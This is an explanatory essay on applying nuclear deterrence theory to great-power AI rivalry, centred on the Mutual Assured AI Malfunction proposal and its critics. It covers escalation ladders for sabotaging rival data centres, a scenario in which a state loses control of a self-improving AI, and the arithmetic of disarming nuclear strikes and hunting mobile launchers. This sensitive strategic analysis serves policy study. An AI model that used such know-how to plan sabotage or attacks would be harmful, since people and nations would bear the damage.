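# Nuclear deterrence theory applied to great-power rivalry over AI

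## What deterrence requires, and the proposal to deter AI projects

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making the act look likely to fail or to bring the rival more harm than benefit. Most of the theory dates from the two decades after 1945, when strategists had to work out what purpose nuclear weapons could serve. Since 2025, some writers have applied it to artificial intelligence. They expect AI to become so powerful that a country far enough ahead could dominate every other, and they ask whether the great powers could prevent a race for that position by threatening to disable one another's AI projects.

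The American strategist Bernard Brodie set out the original problem of deterrence in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946). After Hiroshima, a few aircraft could destroy a city and nothing could reliably stop them, so he asked what armed forces were for. They had existed to win wars, but Brodie wrote that their "chief purpose must be to avert them".

Brodie argued that a force that cannot block an attack can still prevent one by threatening retaliation. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had described the bomb as a weapon for aggressors, but Brodie objected that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. An attacker that expected to lose its own cities a few hours or days later would not think any victory worth the loss. He therefore thought the first job of American policy was to guarantee that the country could still strike back after an attack. He worried most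 about situations in which an aggressor could ignore the threat of retaliation, most obviously when it had a monopoly of the bomb. Among the most disastrous situations he could imagine was one in which a state had secretly built up such a monopoly in violation of an international ban.

Brodie's threat is deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to inflict harm in return for the act. The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished this from deterrence by denial, which means threatening to make the act fail. A fortified border deters by denial because the invader expects to fail, while a missile aimed at the invader's capital deters by punishment because the invasion might succeed and still not be worth the retaliation. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Snyder analysed deterring an attack and defending against one as parts of a single problem, and asked how a government should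 balance them.

### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

A threat of denial is easier to believe than a threat of punishment. A state under invasion wants to stop the invader, whatever it said beforehand. Punishment recovers nothing once the act is done, and against a nuclear power it invites worse harm in return. The rival knows this, so it has reason to doubt the threat. Strategists use the term "credibility" for the degree to which the rival believes that the threatener would carry out its threat.

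In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defines a threat strictly, as a promise to do something one would clearly prefer not to do when the time came. He uses "warning" for a statement of what one would have reason to do anyway. A threat works only if the threatener has arranged to have no choice about carrying it out, or appears to have.

He used a small game to show why. Ann moves first. Her favourite option leaves Bob to choose between an outcome that pays Ann 2 and Bob 1, and an outcome that pays both of them nothing. Bob will take his 1, so Ann gets her 2. But suppose Bob can commit beforehand to choosing the outcome that pays nothing unless Ann takes her other option, which pays her 1. If she believes him, she compares 1 with 0 and takes the other option. If she doesn't, she goes ahead as before, and Bob is bound to carry out a threat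 he regrets making. The threat doesn't have to hurt Ann more than Bob, though people often suppose that it must.

*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev 2014) lists three ways a government can commit itself: reducing its freedom of action, changing its future payoffs and manipulating risk. Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment* gives examples. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and the enemy has to plan accordingly. Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese mainland from which they could hardly withdraw under fire. This bound him to fight, and more or less bound the United States to help him.

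A government can make it hard for itself to back down by staking its reputation. Schelling read the American resolution of 1955 on defending Formosa (Taiwan) as a public ceremony that ensured the United States would lose an intolerable amount of prestige if it retreated. He also thought that commitments reinforce one another, since a country that gives way in one place gives its rival reason to doubt it in the next. Another way to commit is to station troops where an attack could kill them. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Red Army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and their deaths would have left Washington no graceful way out.

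Schelling also advised tying threats to visible deeds, because a rival can argue endlessly about intentions. He recommended leaving few loopholes, because the rival will find them and expect the threatening state to use them. When a single threat seems too terrible to be believed, he suggested dividing it into a series of smaller ones, so that the first mild responses make the later threats more credible.

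### How likely the response must be

Even a well-made commitment leaves some doubt, but deterrence can work despite a fair amount of it. Brodie thought that a good chance of retaliation, or merely the belief that there is one, is enough. How good the chance must be depends on the stakes. The reference article *Deterrence theory* gives the general rule that the harm from the threatened response times its probability must exceed the benefit of the act times the probability of obtaining it.

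Suppose that a state gains B if its forbidden act goes unhindered, loses C if the response hits it, and gets 0 if it refrains. Let p be the chance of the response, as the state itself judges it. Acting is then worth

(1 − p)B − pC

on average, and the state refrains when this is below zero, that is, when

p > B/(B + C).

If B = 10 and C = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. At p = 0.3, the act has an expected value of 7 − 12 = −5, so a calculating state refrains. At p = 0.1, the expected value is 9 − 4 = 5, so the state goes ahead.

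Valuing refraining at 0 assumes that a state that refrains will not be struck. Schelling observed that a threat of destruction may deter only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy a rival who complies. If the state expects the blow with probability q even when it refrains, then refraining is worth −qC, and the threshold rises to (B + qC)/(B + C). In the example, q = 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.28. If q is as high as p, no threat deters, because refraining does not make the blow less likely.

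Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. It depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. The potential loss is then so great that even a small chance of it is enough to deter an attack. If the loss C is a thousand times the gain B, the probability p of that loss need only exceed about 0.001.

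### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Developers produce a modern AI system in a training run, a computation lasting weeks or months that adjusts a huge set of numbers until the system performs well. The run takes place in a data centre, a large building full of AI chips, processors made for this kind of arithmetic. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence recursion is AI research in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

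The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They describe a recursion in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They argue that states will not let a rival get through such a year undisturbed. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

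Schelling wrote that a nation on the threshold of an "absolutely potent" surprise weapon may have reason to renounce it, in case a desperate enemy strikes while it still can. In MAIM, superintelligence takes the place of that weapon. The leading state may lose control of what it builds, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the likely result of a recursion at full speed. Or the leader may keep control and gain a decisive strategic advantage, which they call a "strategic monopoly", a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. They have in mind a burst of military invention, with sensors that find hidden submarines and missile launchers, or a missile shield that works. Both outcomes threaten the rival's survival, so it has no reason to wait and see which one occurs. A recursion might also fail to produce superintelligence, but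 the rival cannot know that in advance, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to treat the attempt itself as a severe escalation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites two precedents. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both would have been preventive attacks, meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later, rather than preemptive ones, which answer an attack believed to be imminent. Neither attack took place, so the precedents are stronger evidence that fear of a rival can lead serious people to consider such attacks than that governments carry them out.

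Frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips in a few conspicuous places, so Hendrycks and colleagues think a capable state could disable such a project fairly easily. No present defence can shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground might take three to five times longer than building an ordinary data centre, adding several years, and push total spending into the hundreds of billions. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is also a hard engineering problem, and refitting the site would be close to impossible if the project then needed ten times as many chips. Spies, disloyal insiders and hackers would remain a danger throughout, and rivals could sabotage the site while it was being built.

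The responses form an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyberattack on data centres or their power supply, and kinetic attack (physical attack with weapons). At the top are broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. The authors doubt that anyone would need to go as far as kinetic attack.

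In Snyder's terms, most of this ladder is denial, because sabotage makes the project fail. Only the top rung clearly adds punishment. A state whose project fails loses its money and some time, but it keeps its cities. If B stays at 10 but the loss falls to 2, p must exceed 10/12, or about 0.83. A prize as large as world dominance raises that threshold further. MAD could work with only a slim chance of retaliation, but sabotage that does the target little harm beyond stopping the project has to be nearly certain.

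Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to remain stable on its own. They propose that rivals set out the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and build up their cyber capabilities so that they need not resort to missiles. Rivals should also put large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and agree not to fortify them. Inspections would help each side distinguish data centres used for recursive AI self-improvement from those that merely serve consumers, perhaps using AI inspectors that report a verdict without revealing secrets. They also suggest off-switches that would let several states jointly halt a project. Controls on chip smuggling would keep rogue regimes and extremists, whom threats may not deter, from pursuing dangerous AI projects. These measures are meant to allow time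 for verification, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the stalemate to last for decades.

The proposal contains both descriptive claims and recommendations, and a reader can accept the first without the second. The descriptive claims are that a bid for AI dominance endangers rivals, that AI projects are open to sabotage, and that states will therefore threaten sabotage whether or not anyone has a theory about it. Everything in the previous paragraph is a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) insist on this distinction in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They say that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing to superintelligence, which would be dangerous under any doctrine.

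That is fair, but it changes what the argument depends on. In the original paper, the threat of sabotage already "stabilizes the strategic landscape" and needs only a shared recognition of where everyone stands, not lengthy treaty negotiations. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. On the later view, stability comes from the recommendations, most of which need the rival's agreement.

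### Is it MAD, or the reverse?

Hendrycks and colleagues draw the comparison with MAD themselves. In both cases, as they tell it, a pursuit of monopoly gives way to a standoff once each side grasps that it is vulnerable. They point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their own missile defences to keep that vulnerability in place, and they want a similar understanding about fortified data centres. MAIM would not replace MAD. It would add a second shared vulnerability to the nuclear one. The reply to critics conceded several differences, and the two arrangements line up roughly like this:

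| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | nuclear attack | a bid for AI dominance |
| Timing of the response | after the attack | before the project succeeds |
| What has to stay vulnerable | each side's cities | each side's AI projects |
| Intended duration | indefinite | some years, until states can verify restraint |

Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND objects to the second row. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that the nuclear peace held because neither side could strike first with impunity, whereas MAIM requires that both sides can. He grants that the superpowers explored first-strike weapons, but he thinks their leaders always understood that using them would be futile.

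Schelling compared the balance of terror to an exchange of hostages, in which each side leaves its population exposed to the other. He added that the balance is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) therefore combined exposed cities with protected weapons. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, is a precedent for leaving the hostages exposed. An equivalent of the protected weapons is harder to find in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because the data centre is both the hostage and the thing the rival fears. A data centre left alone might become a weapon, and Mazarr and two RAND colleagues have argued that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could perhaps prevent the attack altogether. A government that waited under MAD lost little because it could still retaliate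 later, but one that waits too long under MAIM may have no response left.

Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered critics who measured MAIM against MAD. They wrote that the parallel is "pedagogical" and that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI. MAD relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on preemption, which they liken to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM also does not require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage, since the risk of losing the project is a deterrent regardless of who might cause the loss. (Brodie had thought it inconceivable that a nuclear attacker could stay anonymous.) They add that MAD has lasted although its assumptions fit reality imperfectly in several ways.

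This reply successfully defends the idea's coherence, because the condition p > B/(B + C) doesn't depend on who strikes or whether the strike is retaliation. But if MAIM is not a kind of MAD, it loses the support of the decades without nuclear war, and its nearest precedents are campaigns against weapons programmes. Iran is an awkward choice of precedent because it is far weaker than the United States and has no nuclear arsenal with which to respond. And where a state has to keep disrupting a programme, the threat alone has not stopped it, so the state is relying on prevention by force rather than deterrence. Prevention may still delay a dangerous project, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that their measures would be useful even against a rival who kept racing.

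Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about fortifying data centres. He would have the United States and China promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and would have the United States harden and disperse its data centres so that nobody could gain by striking first. Protected missiles served the same purpose under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja think this construction could look like a drastic escalation, because it would remove rivals' means of checking a bid for dominance. The disagreement rests on different expectations about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with no moment at which a lead becomes hegemony, and if so, a hardened data centre is not much of a threat. It would be a very serious threat if recursive self-improvement could turn a few months' lead into dominance. Mazarr also says that perceptions will matter at least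 as much as reality. This counts against his own advice to harden, because a rival who believes in recursive self-improvement, rightly or not, has the strongest reason to strike while the site is still under construction.

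## Judging whether a threat against an AI project would work

For MAIM to deter a government, some act has to trigger the sabotage, the rival has to notice that act in time, and the sabotage has to stop the project. The government also has to expect all of this beforehand. Critics have given reasons to doubt each condition.

### Is there a red line?

A red line is the stated act that triggers the threatened response. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, since nobody is likely to mistake a nuclear attack for anything else. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the red line, and they distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people.

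The most detailed criticism of this line is *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence. MIRI thinks the line comes too late, because once a company has AI systems that could carry out a recursion, it can move them from ordinary programming to AI research, and rivals may have very little time to respond. A state could also use "salami slicing", advancing in steps so small that none of them justifies an attack. Moving the line back to some dangerous capability doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained to be a better programmer also becomes a better AI researcher, and developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be.

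Suppose a company announces that AI writes most of its code, while people still choose the experiments and check the results. The company has not crossed the line, because its research is not fully autonomous. But an official in a rival government who feared a recursion could take the announcement as a sign that one was coming, while a less worried colleague could point out that people were still in charge. MIRI expects the help that AI gives researchers to grow smoothly. If it does, neither official could easily say when the research had become fully autonomous.

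Mazarr doubts that a clear line exists. He expects progress to be gradual and uneven and to require a variety of new training methods, and he thinks many gains will take years to pass through laboratories and factories. If he is right, MAIM has no trigger but also less to prevent, because no single step would give a rival hegemony. The lack of a line is most dangerous if progress looks smooth until a recursion begins and then becomes abrupt.

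Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Talks could make a vague line clearer over time, and a country could use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia cannot know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its drones, but it is more careful than if it knew that nobody would shoot.

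These examples are only partly reassuring. A vague line lowers p, the builder's estimate of the chance of a response, and a threat of sabotage, unlike one of nuclear retaliation, works only if p is high. Also, both sides can recognise a blackout or a drone crossing a border, but a company could start a recursion without anything visible happening outside its offices.

### Seeing the line crossed, and knowing who struck

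Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes that a watching government could make. The government might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, and attack for no reason. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but Arnold thinks that advances in algorithms, model design and the use of data may matter as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model developed far more cheaply than American companies' models. Arnold also fears that each side, knowing the other might strike on poor information, would feel pressure to strike first.

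MIRI's alternative is to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Such a line would be easier to monitor, though MIRI accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of AI. Arnold's point about algorithms is a problem here too, because a fixed limit on computing power allows increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit.

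The defenders of MAIM rely on inspections, which they argue a state has the leverage to demand because it can threaten sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and needs a believable threat to obtain inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state could start with espionage, since security at most AI companies is lax.

But spying could raise tensions further. Arnold warns in AI Frontiers that a spy who can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be able to steal the means of building it. An inspector looking for a recursion would presumably need to see many of the same secrets.

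A builder whose project fails may struggle to identify the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, include clear attribution among seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They argue that AI could imitate another country's code and communications well enough to hide the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja pointed out that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, and anonymity may even make the threat more believable. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND notes that retaliation is a weak deterrent against attackers who expect to stay hidden.

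But Mueller adds that attacks subtle enough to hide may also do less damage. Anonymity also makes mild sabotage less useful as a warning. If a company blames a failed training run on faulty software, it won't learn that it has crossed anyone's red line. A government that suspects sabotage may blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

### Would an attack stop the project?

Even a well-aimed attack might only delay a project. Developers check a model's performance throughout training, so if someone tampers with it, they can resume from an earlier saved copy. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and a developer can store copies elsewhere. Bombing the data centre would destroy neither those copies nor the researchers' knowledge of how to make a better model. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could move training to another site, spread it over several, or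 build in a hardened underground facility.

MIRI also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which participants act out a race to advanced AI. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI's author had not yet seen a scenario in which hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development. Games like these are weak evidence about what real governments could achieve.

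Defenders of MAIM have better arguments about hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. Delaney notes that computing power is still very concentrated, and that defending it would take time and money, which might let a rival catch up. Delaney also suggests that an attacker could insert malicious code into a training run, or merely claim to have done so. Either might make the builder afraid to use its own model for military work.

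Growth in chip production shortens the delay an attack can cause. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it but leaves the supply of new chips intact. A year later the country has 1.1 times as many chips as before the attack, instead of twice as many, which puts it about ten months behind. After two years it has 3.1 times as many instead of 4, and is between four and five months behind. Attacking the chip factories would cause a longer delay, but Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use, so an attack on the American supply would involve another country.

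Attempts to stop nuclear programmes are the nearest historical evidence:

| Target | Time bought | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| China, early 1960s | None: American officials considered an attack but did not order one | China tested a bomb in October 1964, and the United States learned to live with it |
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Israel destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never replaced it | Iraq put more people and money into a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War |
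| Iran, Stuxnet computer worm, about 2009–10 | Estimates run from very little to about two years | Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and expanded enrichment |
| Iran, air strikes of June 2025 | American estimates ran from a few months to two years | Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, and was at war with the United States again by March 2026 |
| Iran, strikes of 2026 | Too early to judge | Iran struck back at targets in the Gulf, including data centres |

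MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Even so, a delay of a year or two could matter a great deal just before superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for only some years. More troubling, Iraq and Iran both became harder to inspect after they were attacked, and an AI project that went into hiding would be even harder to find. None of the attacked countries had nuclear weapons, and the United States held back from attacking China even before China had a bomb.

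In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which supports the claim that data centres are vulnerable to attack. But Iran was already fighting the United States, and it hit commercial sites in two countries that have no nuclear weapons. Attacking an AI project inside a nuclear power in peacetime would be much riskier.

### Would a nuclear power believe the threat?

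Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think a threat against an AI project would not work. As Mazarr restates their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that giving up an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A state facing that choice might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

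The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, or they might not see much need to attack. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China could let American companies reach the frontier first, copy what they did, and try to make better use of it. Sabotage would interfere with that plan.

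Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, because that is already their job. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression. They expect other governments to accept this view, as governments came to accept mutual assured destruction, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930.

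Threats on the lower steps of the escalation ladder are convincing. It's easy to believe that China would hack an American AI company, but hacking may only slow the company down. Missile strikes would do more damage, but a nuclear power has more reason to doubt that anyone would launch them.

Two other RAND researchers have examined when a government might take that risk. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider attacks motivated by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from a later version of their paper:

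- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well a preventive attack would work
- what it would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

Leaders feel the most pressure to attack a rival's AI project when they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to arrive quickly and last. These beliefs would make a threat of sabotage credible, but they also give the builder more reason to race.

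Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. This is a problem for MAIM, which works only if the state that is behind is willing to attack the one that is ahead.

Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the chain, with the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three would happen is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgement,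 but the conclusion of any argument becomes less likely with each uncertain step it depends on.

### An illustrative calculation

The invented numbers from the previous section show that a threat of sabotage works only if p is high. If success is worth 10 to the builder, being sabotaged is worth −2 and refraining is worth 0, the builder refrains only if p is above 0.83.

Suppose the rival has a 0.9 chance of detecting the project, a 0.9 chance of then being willing to attack, and a 0.9 chance of succeeding if it attacks. Then p is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The builder goes ahead, even though each part of the threat looks strong. To deter it, all three chances would have to rise to about 0.94.

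A builder is harder to deter if it fears what the rival will do while it holds back. Suppose this fear makes refraining worth −5. Proceeding is worth 10(1 − p) − 2p, which falls below −5 only if p is above 1.25, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if the builder were certain of sabotage, it would expect −2 from proceeding, which is better than −5. A threat of sabotage cannot work on a government that thinks holding back would be worse than being sabotaged.

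In that situation, better cyberweapons don't help. The rival has to make restraint less frightening by convincing the builder that it won't race ahead itself. Inspection could provide some of that reassurance by letting each side see that the other is holding back, and it also improves detection. If reassurance brought the value of refraining back to 0, and inspection raised the chance of detection to 0.99 and the chance of a successful attack to 0.95, then p would be 0.85, just above the threshold.

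A rival could instead threaten something worse than sabotage. If the loss were 40 instead of 2, p would need to exceed only 0.3, even if refraining were worth −5. But the rival is less likely to carry out such a threat. If its willingness fell from 0.9 to 0.3, p would be 0.24 and deterrence would fail again. MIRI expects MAIM to need such threats and warns that they carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

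A more modest version of MAIM has a lower threshold to meet. Hendrycks and Khoja say that tying the threat to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, could push a determined rival towards safer ones. Suppose that a slower approach is worth 4 to the builder and provokes no attack. The builder then compares the recursion with 4 instead of 0, and the threshold falls to 6/12, or 0.5. A p of 0.73 is enough. So a threat that could not stop a country from developing advanced AI might still affect how it does so, if the country making the threat can tell the two approaches apart and would tolerate the slower one.

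### Making AI projects able to survive attack

RAND researchers have proposed the opposite policy of deterring attacks on AI projects instead of the projects themselves. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry inspired the proposal. Its aim is to avoid a strategic disaster however the race to AGI goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

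Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. Besides the mutual promises and hardened data centres already described, he wants the United States to gather much better intelligence on AI programmes abroad, keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and strengthen cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and disaster recovery across society.

The promises would be cheap, but Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The protection would be expensive. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains that a state pays most of the cost of defence in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Protection also requires duplicate facilities and security measures that slow researchers down, which is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks that being first matters. Protecting only part of the industry may achieve little, because an attacker can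 attack whatever remains exposed. In the United States, private companies own most of this infrastructure, and the government may struggle to make them accept the loss of efficiency.

Protecting data centres also makes threats against them less effective. Mueller writes, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." If both countries protected their data centres well enough to cut the chance of successful sabotage from 0.9 to 0.4, p in the example would fall from 0.73 to 0.32, too low to deter even the recursion in the modest version of MAIM. Each country would be safer from a sudden attack on its AI industry, but if one began a recursion that its own researchers could not control, the other would be much less able to stop it.

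## Judging whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The case for MAIM assumes that a large enough lead in AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage even over nuclear powers. That would be hard to achieve while those powers could still destroy the leading state's cities. The leading state would probably need to be capable of a disarming strike, a first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate effectively.

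The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence depends on what a country could still use after an attack, which he called "a capability to strike second". He was responding to the many commentators in the 1950s who assumed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance of one of those bombers surviving at about one in a million, even if each stood in its own blast-resistant shelter.

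Survival was only one of six requirements on his list. A retaliatory force also had to be safe and affordable in peacetime, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy its targets despite any shelters. An attacker could concentrate on whichever requirement the force was least able to meet.

### How much would survive

A missile silo is a reinforced underground shaft. Attackers know where it is, so it protects the missile only if they cannot land a warhead close enough to destroy it. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. The increase came from better navigation and guidance, without much help from AI.

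Mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding. A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile from one concealed place to another, and a missile submarine can stay submerged for months. Both are easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are. Having a large and varied force also helps, because an attacker is more likely to miss something.

A counterforce attack targets a rival's nuclear forces rather than its cities. China's arsenal shows what such an attack would have to achieve. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. Their table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists 320 launchers in new silos, 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, and six submarines carrying 72 missiles.

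Aiming two warheads at each of China's 320 new silos would use 640 warheads and leave about three silos intact, if each warhead had a 90% chance of destroying its target. The United States has enough warheads for this, with over 1,700 deployed, according to The News. But a strike that destroyed 95% of 600 Chinese warheads would still leave 30, and most of China's warheads are many times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

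Destroying every mobile launcher is much harder than destroying most of them. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker that wants a 90% chance of destroying all of 100 launchers needs a success rate s for which s¹⁰⁰ = 0.9, or about 99.9% against each. For China's 132 launchers, the figures are:

| Success rate against each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
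| 90% | 13 | about 1 in a million |
| 95% | 7 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1.3 | 27% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 88% |

The outcomes may not be independent, though. All the launchers might receive orders over the same radio link or sit under the same kind of netting, and a flaw in either could expose many of them at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker has found such a flaw and can destroy all of 100 launchers, and that otherwise it has a 95% chance against each. Its average success rate against each launcher is 96%. If the outcomes were independent, that would give it a 1.7% chance of destroying all 100, but the shared flaw raises the chance to about 20%. Shared flaws in the attacker's own systems can also ruin an attack. If one AI system finds all the targets and a new type of camouflage defeats it, many launchers will survive.

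The warhead count may also make China look safer than it is. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its warheads away from their launchers. They estimate that perhaps 34 were on missiles in January 2026, but they are very unsure of that number. Thirty surviving warheads would deter an attacker only if it believed Chinese crews could fetch and mount them after the strike.

### Finding launchers and submarines

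A mobile launcher can drive away after a satellite detects it and before a warhead arrives. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within an area of about 300 square kilometres after ten minutes, and about 2,800 after thirty. Roads and terrain limit where it can go, but an attacker that loses track of it may have to bombard a large area with nuclear weapons.

AI could shrink that area. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed this possibility in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. American satellites and listening posts already collect more data than human analysts can examine. Developers could train AI to recognise launchers from published pictures, many taken at parades in Beijing, and to combine images with intercepted signals. Radar satellites can also take images at night and through cloud.

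Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that China's launchers might not survive an attack by the huge American arsenal, but doubted that a proposed American radar system could track them continuously. Ten years later, Lieber and Press argued that better sensors and faster data processing were making nuclear forces steadily harder to hide. They also worried that shrinking arsenals left attackers fewer targets. China has since expanded its arsenal, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

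Edward Geist of RAND gave the main theoretical reply in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains Geist's argument that extra data may not reveal where the weapons are. Some of the data will be false, and a computer needs a theory of which data to distrust, which it cannot get from the same data. It also has to reconcile each new source with all the others, and the computation required can grow faster than any computer can handle. Lin points out that this computational limit applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and an approximate answer may take far less computing. But approximate answers are least useful for a disarming strike, which may require a success rate of 99.9%.

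The defender also knows its own forces better than the attacker does, so it can test countermeasures against a simulated attack. Geist thinks AI would help the defender most, by designing deceptions. In a review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) notes that Geist calls such systems "fog-of-war machines". Many countermeasures need no AI, such as draping netting over roads, building tunnels and sending out dummy launchers. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area an attacker has to search, but Winter-Levy warns that it also makes accidents more likely. Shooting down satellites would blind the attacker for a while, but could itself start a war.

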